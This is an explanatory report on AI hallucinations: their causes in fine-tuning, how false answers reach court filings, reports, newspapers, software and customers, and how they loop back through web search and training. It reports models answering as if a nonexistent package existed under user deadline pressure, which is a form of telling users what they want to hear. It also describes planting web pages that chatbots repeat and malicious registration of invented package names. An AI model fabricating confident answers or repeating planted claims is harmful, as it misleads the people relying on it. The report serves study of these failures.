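*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared three explanations: the model runs out of capacity, it learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts, or new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. The researchers taught a model that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and it then made errors about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the city-like name with a code such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model's answers about real cities were unaffected, even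 after it had learned many such facts.

This is good evidence for interference. If capacity were the problem, many coded places should also have caused harm. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowing, both kinds of name should have caused harm, since both taught the model to answer questions about places it had never heard of. The finding by Kang and colleagues can still be right, because it concerns facts a model never knew, whereas the Bergadena experiment measured damage to facts the model did know.

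Interference makes real gaps harder to repair, because new facts usually involve ordinary names. A new driving school, for example, will have a name much like those of other driving schools. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* offers two remedies. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier outputs to keep it from drifting, let the model learn new facts without losing old ones. Freezing some of the weights also protected the old facts, but the model then failed to retain the new ones. Self-distillation is therefore the better choice for closing gaps, while freezing suits teaching a task or a style.

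Fine-tuning may work best on facts that a model partly knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which training only on facts that a model was already likely to answer correctly improved its accuracy on test questions and preserved its earlier knowledge better than training on everything. A developer could use fine-tuning for facts that the model has stored but recalls unreliably, and a document collection for facts it never learned.

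### Teaching the model to decline

Some gaps aren't worth closing, and others can't be closed, such as missing information about a user's location when the system has no access to it. In both cases, the developer can train the model to decline to answer. Kang and colleagues found that wrong answers resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar training examples, so replacing those responses with "I don't know" should make the model more likely to give that response about other unfamiliar subjects.

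Reinforcement learning can undermine this if the reward model has gaps too. A reward model that lacks information about an obscure novelist may give a high score to an invented biography, and the training then encourages more invention. Kang and colleagues found that such errors can make training for factual accuracy much less effective. They got better results on biographies and plots of books and films by controlling how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar material.

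The developer also has to redo the "I don't know" examples for each new model. If a later model has learned the resolution of the Vertex 70V, the old examples will teach it to withhold a correct answer.

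## How do false answers reach court filings, reports, software and customers?

Developers can search their chat logs, but the logs don't show what happens to a false answer after a user pastes it into a document. From then on, only the document's readers can find the error, and most of them never see the chat.

A complete account of how a false answer spread would cover what the user asked, what the model invented, which check was missing, who relied on the result and how someone noticed the error. Court records come closest, because judges question lawyers about their mistakes and publish what they learn.

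### The count of court cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists similar court decisions from around the world.

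The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It had 1,870 on 11 August, as Mondaq (2026) reported, and 1,455 on 17 May. That is 4.8 new entries a day from May to August and 5.2 a day from August to October. Growth had been much faster before, when The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported an eightfold increase over the previous year in Charlotin's data. The recent pace may depend as much on how quickly Charlotin and his contributors can add entries as on how often courts find errors.

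The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database, or 68%. In June, when the database held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, Canada had 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59.

Most people who file invented material in American courts are not lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the database and counted 885 US entries involving people representing themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The other 20 or so involve people such as expert witnesses and judges. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

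We seldom learn what the lawyers asked, or even which tool they used. For 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common tool in the other entries, but roughly 30 to 40 list products sold specifically to lawyers.

Charlotin told The Straits Times that chatbots are good at inventing cases because legal citations always have the same format, which a model can easily fill in, and because no lawyer knows every past case. The only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

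### Why the count is not a rate

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few with unconfirmed allegations of AI use. An entry may record only a warning. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction.

We can't turn the count into an error rate, because no figures exist for how many filings people wrote with AI or how many of those contained made-up material that nobody caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives three reasons why the database probably misses many cases. Readers fail to spot many hallucinations, judges don't mention every one they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the legal databases that Charlotin and others can search.

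The figures support the last of these reasons. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June. If state courts issue the great majority of decisions, we would expect state cases to outnumber federal ones, unless federal litigants are far more careless.

The total also depends on who is counting. In early June Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the two main legal research services had put warnings on fewer, 889 at Lexis and 797 at Westlaw. British counts differ even more. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October. A month later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 for England and Wales, but it had looked only at judgments published in 2026.

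The Bureau's count also includes problems other than hallucination. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to achieve the highest sentence. It's a rare case in which we know the prompt. Copilot produced roughly what the officer asked for, so the fault lay in the request.

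### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In December 2024 a toy company, Flycatcher, sued a group of sellers in New York for trademark infringement. Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claims. His brief cited 60 cases, and 14 of them did not exist, a count he later confirmed to the judge.

Nobody has established what Feldman asked or which tool produced the invented cases. In her February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes his explanations as inconsistent. Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and through vLex, a research service with AI features. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, which he suggested had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and concluded that he had used AI to generate citations and had never verified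 them.

No one checked the cases by looking them up. Feldman no longer paid for a full legal database. He could have used one at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time.

Another defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, found the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely told him that he had already informed the court. MacMull wrote to the judge himself on 26 June, six days after Feldman filed the brief.

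Up to this point the case resembles hundreds of others, but Feldman then made the same mistake twice more.

- In July he answered the judge's demand for an explanation with a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria. It included a quotation that he attributed to the *Mata* decision. Failla searched for the words on Google and found them in a law firm's article about *Mata*.
- In August he submitted another brief, which cited a case called "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C." No such case exists at the volume and page he gave. He had meant a different Himmelstein case, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. MacMull caught this one too.

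On 5 February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's motion and entered default judgment against Affable, which therefore lost without a ruling on its defence. The court will set the damages later. In October she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs (National Law Review, 2026).

The default judgment is far harsher than the usual penalty. The median is $3,000 among US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database that record a sum of money. Failla said she was punishing Feldman for refusing to check his filings and for giving evasive answers, and stressed that she did not object to AI itself. If he had withdrawn the first brief when MacMull wrote to him, the 14 invented cases would probably have done his client much less harm.

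No court ever relied on the 14 cases, so the harm came from the time people spent on them and from the sanction. Affable suffered most, although nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone at Affable knew how Feldman worked.

### Dec v. Mullin

False citations can also reach a court through a lawyer who has never used a chatbot. Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen living in the United States, appealed the denial of an immigration waiver. Her lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and included a made-up quotation. When the judges asked about them at the hearing in February 2026, the lawyer couldn't explain where they came from.

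She denied using AI. In a letter after the hearing, she wrote that she was "way too technologically challenged to even attempt to use AI" and had "presumably copied and pasted" the passage from another brief several months earlier. She had looked for that brief but couldn't find it. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the appeals court found her denial plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the passage came from another brief.

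If she is right, the invented cases appeared in at least two briefs, and she saw no chat that might have made her suspicious. The earlier brief may still be in another court's files. We don't know who wrote it, or whether a judge relied on it.

The government's lawyers also missed the errors, and the judges mildly criticised them for it. The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeal court examines the decision under appeal. Lawyers often reuse such passages because they change little from case to case, and the two sides here agreed on the standard. MacMull had better reason to be suspicious, because Feldman's brief also contained two largely duplicate introductions.

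The court publicly admonished Dec's lawyer but imposed no other penalty, because the errors were few and she had apologised. The errors did not affect the result, as Dec lost on other grounds.

Opponents do often catch such errors. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) contrasts *Dec* with a bankruptcy case from April 2026. In the bankruptcy case, the opposing lawyers noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the lawyers who had filed it, who then reported themselves to the court.

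### When a court adopts the invention

The invented cases in *Flycatcher* and *Dec* never made it into a ruling, but invented material did appear in a federal judge's order in Mississippi. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes the order, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool to help write it. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, quoted invented passages of the law, and attributed statements to fictitious people.

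The judge called these errors clerical and said they did not affect the reasoning. In October 2026 the appeal court disagreed, overturned the injunction and gave the case to another judge. Separately, a state judge in Oklahoma has admitted to using ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

Errors in a court order are more serious than errors in a brief, because people have to obey the order. They may also be easier to miss, since lawyers are used to checking each other's citations rather than the judge's.

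A lawyer can pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 two High Court judges in London criticised a senior crown prosecutor who had cited one. The case came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

Invented cases can enter legal databases. In *Mata*, the judge attached one of the fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the ruling as an example and watermarked it as not to be cited. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text and turned its citations into links. Within days, they had replaced the text with an unsearchable image without links.

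This repair seems to have worked. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the database, but UNC Law Library found only one court that had cited "Varghese", in a ruling about invented cases. But the publishers could isolate "Varghese" only because a judge had already exposed it.

### Reports, papers and newspapers

Outside the courts nobody has to explain an error under oath, so the accounts are thinner.

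In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report covered the computer system that helps the department penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, who teaches law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book by one of his colleagues. It also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version and disclosed in it that the firm had used a GPT-4o system. Deloitte also agreed to repay part of its fee.

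Deloitte said that the recommendations did not depend on the faulty references. That may be true, but a department that pays for a report on whether its penalties are lawful presumably expects the legal sources to support the conclusions. Deloitte's staff and the department both had the report before Rudge, a specialist who happened to know the supposed author, found the problem.

In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were around 1% of the ones it had scanned. It had earlier found similar references in dozens of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large conference in the field.

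An invented reference doesn't make a paper's experiments wrong, but it does suggest that the authors had not read what they cited. GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, but anyone can check them by looking up the references it listed. We can't tell from the list how many papers cite real work that fails to support their claims, because a program that only looks for missing titles will pass those.

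On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books in a special supplement. Ten of them did not exist, including "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly a novel by Isabel Allende. A freelance writer for King Features, a company that supplies material to many newspapers, had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. No editor at the Sun-Times had reviewed the supplement before it was printed. The list also ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

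Readers noticed within two days and posted pictures of the page online. New book lists are among the easiest things in a newspaper to check, because people try to buy the books. If the writer had instead printed the chatbot's wrong answer about how many hours of sun tomatoes need, there would probably have been no scandal.

### A company's own chatbot

In the cases so far, somebody copied the false statement into a document. A chatbot on a company's website sends any false statement straight to the customer.

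*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal's decision from February 2024, is the standard example. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page that made this clear. Moffatt bought the tickets, travelled and applied for the money, but Air Canada refused to pay.

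The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that he could have read the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the company's website was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The case still shows how much has to happen before the public hears about an error like this. Moffatt relied on the answer and lost money, kept a screenshot, and spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. A customer who didn't pursue a claim would have left no trace outside the company's records.

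### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that other people have published. A single command installs a package from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it often names packages to install, and some of them don't exist.

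This usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But anyone can register an unused name. If a criminal has published harmful code under the name the model invented, the installation succeeds and the code can run on the programmer's computer. Checking that the package exists does not protect against this.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent such names. They took about half their prompts from questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from any installation commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code and the task would require. They compared the names with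 lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

Of 2.23 million software package names that language models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

Many of the invented names recurred. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. A recurring name is more dangerous because many programmers will receive it, and it is harder to catch by asking the model again because the answer doesn't change.

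Newer models from the leading developers invent package names at about the same rate as the best models did in 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts through five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the commercial ones.

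The comparison with 2024 is only approximate, because Churilov took package names from the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly got them by asking the models follow-up questions. Small decisions about what to count also affect the rates. Churilov's earlier drafts counted some correct code as an error, because a package's name in code sometimes differs from its name in the registry. Correcting these and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

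The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking here, as it did for SimpleQA. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package name (5.0%) and the lowest per prompt (2.2%), largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they produced did not exist.

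The rate also rises when the user supplies the false name, which a programmer could easily have read in someone else's AI-written code. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers told 17 models that the user was on a deadline and needed a certain npm package, which did not exist. Sixteen answered as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of settings and a security tip. In another test, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which would reassure many programmers who might otherwise have looked it up.

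All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. About half are one character away from the name of a real package, so the models may have learned the same common mistakes from the web. Asking a second model is unlikely to help catch these shared names.

There is limited evidence of the danger in practice. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented, and at least one contained malicious code. Others may be harmless, since researchers sometimes register such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious code until the registries removed it. Churilov counted registrations, not installations, so we don't know whether anyone was harmed.

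### Which errors become public

These routes differ greatly in how easily someone outside the organisation can find an error.

| Route | What an outsider can check | Who usually finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Whether the cited case exists | The opposing lawyer or the judge |
| Consultancy report | The references, if the client publishes the report | A specialist in the subject |
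| Scientific paper | The references | A reader, or a company with a checking program |
| Newspaper | Names, titles and dates | Readers |
| Software | Whether the package exists and who published it | The programmer, when installation fails |
| Company chatbot | Nothing, unless the customer shares the chat | A customer who loses money |

Courts have three advantages in catching false answers that few other places share. Filings usually go on the record, every citation names a particular volume and page, and the other side benefits from finding a mistake. Failla's fee award strengthens that incentive, since a lawyer who exposes an opponent's invented cases may now be paid for the work.

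An office memo has none of these. Suppose somebody exposes one in five invented citations in court filings but only one in 5,000 invented figures in memos. If there were 100 public cases of each, there would be 500 invented citations and 500,000 invented figures in total. These rates are made up, but the real ones could easily differ by as much. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether lawyers are more careless with chatbots than accountants or doctors.

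Collections of incidents from many fields have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) gathers several articles about invented legal citations and classes them as incidents. The monitor can include only errors that journalists cover, and they are more likely to cover a lawyer in trouble with a judge than a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

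The record is also skewed towards reference failures, which anyone can establish in a few minutes. Nearly all the cases above involve one. A content-grounding failure takes longer to prove, because somebody has to read the source and then argue about what it means. Charlotin's database does include misrepresented cases, but a busy judge will find it much easier to write that a case does not exist than that it does not quite support the point. False statements with no citation are harder still to trace.

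The public record, like users' complaints to developers, includes only the errors that somebody recognised. The most damaging false answers may be ones that nobody has questioned, such as a wrong drug dose that a patient's family never connected with a chatbot. Most such answers, unlike those in court filings, leave no document that an outsider could check later.

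## Can false answers return to models through the web and training data?

If a chatbot invents Adam Kalai's birthday and the date ends up on a website, a search tool may find that page the next time somebody asks, and the chatbot may cite it. A developer may also include the page in the training data for a new model. Models can learn falsehoods from text they write during their own training, which never appears on the web. Chatbots in public use have repeated false claims from web pages, but most of the evidence on training comes from laboratory experiments.

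### False pages in search results

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, described how he had published a blog post ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and citing a championship that does not exist. CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026) reports that less than 24 hours after the post appeared, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. The speed suggests that these tools found the post through web search, because developers don't retrain and release a model in a day. Futurism points out that the models' training data contained nothing on this subject, so nothing in it competed with the blog post.

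A medical case is more worrying but harder to trace. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. She planted it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints say that the research is made up and thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested bixonimania to people with sore eyelids, though only after ruling out more common conditions.

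A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the paper made the condition seem more real to the models, but she doesn't report a measurement. Her account also doesn't establish whether the chatbots found her text through search or had learned it in training.

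Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often chatbots repeat a planted page. They made up 56 claims, mostly on subjects about which ChatGPT could find little or nothing online, and published a web page for each. One claim was that small aircraft are always red, which the page linked to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical wording, which gave 504 answers. In 31% of the answers, the model used the planted page, cited it or listed it as a source.

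The result depended mostly on how visible the page was to search engines.

| Site that hosted the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, indexed by Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site that search engines had to discover unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 149 answers that used or cited a false page, 73% gave no warning about it. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not reliably keep false pages out of the answers.

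The 31% isn't a rate for ordinary questions, because Guerra and colleagues chose subjects with almost no competing pages and asked questions that already contained the false claim or an unusual term from the page. But the web often has little information on the subjects that models know badly. If someone publishes a chatbot's wrong opening hours for a village driving school, those may be the only hours online. Copies of a false answer could make the problem worse by looking like independent confirmation, but the experiment did not test this.

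*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with search often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages. An extract that names bixonimania probably won't include the sentence saying that the paper is a hoax.

People planted all of these falsehoods on purpose. A chatbot's unintentional error on a web page would look much the same to a search tool, so it could presumably return in the same way. But these cases don't show how often that happens.

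### A model that reads its own articles

Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the full loop in *RAG Collapse* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They gave a model real web pages and asked it a question, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, ten times. They then had the model expand one answer into an article, added the article to the sources, and asked again. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers became essentially the same.

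One article was often enough to start the process. In one version of the experiment, the share of questions comparing products, people or places that had uniform answers rose from about 3% to 23% after a single article replaced one of the five to ten original sources.

The models cited 39% of their own articles, compared with 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. Quality explains only part of this difference. Among pages that GPT-5.2 rated highest for relevance, organisation and directness, the models cited 38% of their own articles and 13% of the others. A model may therefore be more likely to cite a hallucination when it comes from that model's own earlier output.

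Druck and Smith didn't test whether false answers return to models, because they left out questions with one correct answer. They measured a loss of variety, and a list of streamers can be uniform without being false. They also added no new human writing during the simulations, and they don't claim to have shown that the same loop occurs in public chatbots.

Public chatbots already cite a lot of AI-written text. GPTZero's detector classed 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Most questions asked for rankings or comparisons, which attract marketing copy. For general advice questions, the share was 27.5%.

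### Training on text that models wrote

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare cases disappeared first, and later models produced a narrow range of text that no longer reflected the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

Druck and Smith explain the cause with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that you never see a 2. If that happens and you make a new die whose odds match those ten rolls, the new die can never show a 2.

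Rare facts can disappear in the same way, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Suppose each generation writes as much text as it was trained on, and the next generation learns only from that text. A fact mentioned once in the original text has a 37% chance of being missing from the first generation's text and a 73% chance of being gone by the fifth. The chance of losing a fact by the fifth generation falls to about 4% if it was mentioned ten times, and to practically zero if it was mentioned 100 times.

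Real models are likely to lose rare facts faster because developers often set them to favour probable words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that this removes rare material from the generated text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) argues that this bias would make even a perfect model write too much about common material.

Model collapse is therefore mainly a loss of true facts. It can still lead to false answers, because models often guess when they do not know a fact.

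The most alarming results assume that model-written text completely replaces human text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that collapse is then inevitable, whatever the size of the model. But a developer can keep the old human text and add to it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes several studies in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse, and others in which fresh human data helped stabilise training. The accumulation studies used simple statistical models and diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, so they are weaker evidence about facts in chatbots.

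Avoiding complete collapse also doesn't preserve every rare fact at full strength. Suppose that a share λ of each generation's training data comes from the previous model, and that models mention a certain village by-law only half as often as their training data do. If the by-law has frequency f in human text, its frequency in the training data settles at

f × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ/2)

When half the data comes from models, the by-law keeps two-thirds of its original frequency. It keeps 18% when 90% of the data comes from models, and disappears when all of it does. Human text therefore keeps the by-law in the data, but a new model may learn it too weakly to recall it.

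Rarity should also limit the spread of most hallucinations. If a false birthday appears on only one website, a new model will probably learn it weakly or not at all. The errors most likely to return through pretraining are those that appear on many pages, either because people copy them or because different models keep making them. The 104 nonexistent package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented are good candidates.

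This loop is hard to observe in public chatbots. If a new model repeats an old model's error, it may have learned the error from the web or produced it independently. An invented word such as bixonimania would make a better test, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Researchers could turn off search and ask about the word, comparing models whose training data end before it first appeared with models whose data end later.

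### Falsehoods learned from a model's own reasoning

A model's false statements can also return to it during training without ever reaching the web. When developers use reinforcement learning on factual questions, the reward often depends only on the final answer, but training reinforces all the text that led to it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name the island between the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. In its reasoning, the model first wrote that these were probably the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then corrected itself and gave the right answer, Goat Island. Rewarding that answer also makes the model more likely to produce the mistake it corrected.

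Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 quiz questions from TriviaQA. In a separate experiment they used the same number of questions about stories and articles. They collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, then turned each into a multiple-choice question in which the falsehood was one of four options. For each falsehood they calculated

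memorisation = average recall after the training step − recall just before it

where recall is the percentage of tests in which the model picks the falsehood.

For the quiz questions, GPT-4.1-mini picked out suspect statements and checked them on the web. It labelled a statement false only if it was definitely wrong, and treated anything partly true, vague or impossible to verify as true. One of the researchers checked 200 of the statements labelled false and found that 98% were false. This labelling misses some falsehoods, but makes it unlikely that the models were merely learning true facts.

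Recall of the falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on. Falsehoods that had led to wrong answers, which training discourages, became about 1 point less likely. These comparisons are good evidence that the reward caused the increase.

On the quiz questions, the models memorised falsehoods they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. They memorised most from the hardest questions. This fits the training method, which reinforces a right answer most strongly when most other attempts fail. The models also became less likely to reject the falsehoods. When "none of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the training step.

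The main limitation is the multiple-choice format, because a model that picks a falsehood from a list won't necessarily state it in a normal conversation. In a sample of 200 quiz-based tests, about 80% did not offer the true answer, so many of the models' choices were between falsehoods. The other 39 tests are more informative. In those, the number of true answers chosen fell from 27 to 15 over the course of training, while the number of times the models chose the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. That is a small sample, but Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability of the models writing the falsehoods rose sharply after training.

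The training still raised accuracy on new quiz questions by about 3 points over two passes through the data, so a model can improve on a benchmark while it memorises falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal consider their method broadly similar to what commercial developers use, but they did not test a public chatbot.

### What filters and records of origin can do

A record of origin shows who published a text, when, and sometimes whether a model wrote it. Publication dates are useful because text from before chatbots can't contain their hallucinations. Developers could give such text extra weight in training, though it doesn't cover recent events. *Context Collapse* lists two remedies for newer text: hidden watermarks in model output, and detectors that let developers give machine-written text less weight.

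Neither remedy checks whether a statement is true. A filter that removes AI-written pages removes accurate ones too and keeps human-written falsehoods such as Germain's blog post. It also misses a biography that someone wrote by hand after getting the birthday from a chatbot. Druck and Smith write that detectors can be accurate on purely machine-written text but are easy to fool, and that researchers know less about how well they work on text that people have edited.

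In a separate test on existing web pages, Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT was slightly less likely to retrieve pages with clear signs of origin, such as a named author and a date. Search tools could favour such pages instead. Better ranking can also suppress harmful content. In experiments reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a traditional keyword ranker let through about 19% of harmful content, and rankers based on language models let through less.

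Deleting a page that makes a false claim stops search tools from finding it once their indexes update, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned the claim. The bixonimania preprints are no longer online, for example, but a model trained on them could still suggest the condition.

Filters on web text don't remove falsehoods that a model writes during training. To stop a model from memorising those, a developer would have to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, which takes a lot of work when the reasoning is long. Atmakuru and Goyal also warn that penalising every false statement could make a model less likely to try out ideas and reject the bad ones, a process that helps it solve problems in mathematics and code.

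## Do web search and source citations prevent wrong answers?

Web search can bring a planted page into an answer, but it can also supply facts that a model never learned. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking got 55% right from memory. With web search it can get 95.1% right, according to Fan and colleagues. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's questions are probably faulty.

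SimpleQA suits search unusually well because, unlike many real questions, each of its questions has one short answer that doesn't change over time. Even with browsing on, GPT-5-main made a major error in 11.6% of its responses to typical ChatGPT prompts.

### From the question to the cited answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare retrieval to answering with the book open in *Hallucination-Free?*. The process has five steps, and each can introduce errors. Most of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied AI assistants' answers to questions about the news.

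1. The model either starts a search or answers from memory. In late May 2025, Gemini answered that the Pope was Francis, who had died in April. It cited no source, so it may not have searched at all.
2. The model turns the question into search queries. A query can leave out an important detail, such as the year or the country, or repeat the user's mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge, perhaps because the names matched.
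3. The search system ranks documents, often by how closely their text resembles the query, and passes a few to the model. A close match can still be out of date. Copilot answered that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006.
4. The model writes an answer, using both the documents and its memory. It can misread the documents or let old training data override them. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death.
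5. The system attaches citations. ChatGPT also named Francis as Pope, and cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

### Longer answers with required citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, published in February 2026, to test models on questions that are harder to answer with a quick search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model writes two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts instruct the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

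To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields, and took up to five claims at random from each response. An automatic judge with web access looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source was missing, was misidentified, or did not support the claim. For programming, it marked a whole response as a hallucination if the code used a package or function that doesn't exist.

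The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
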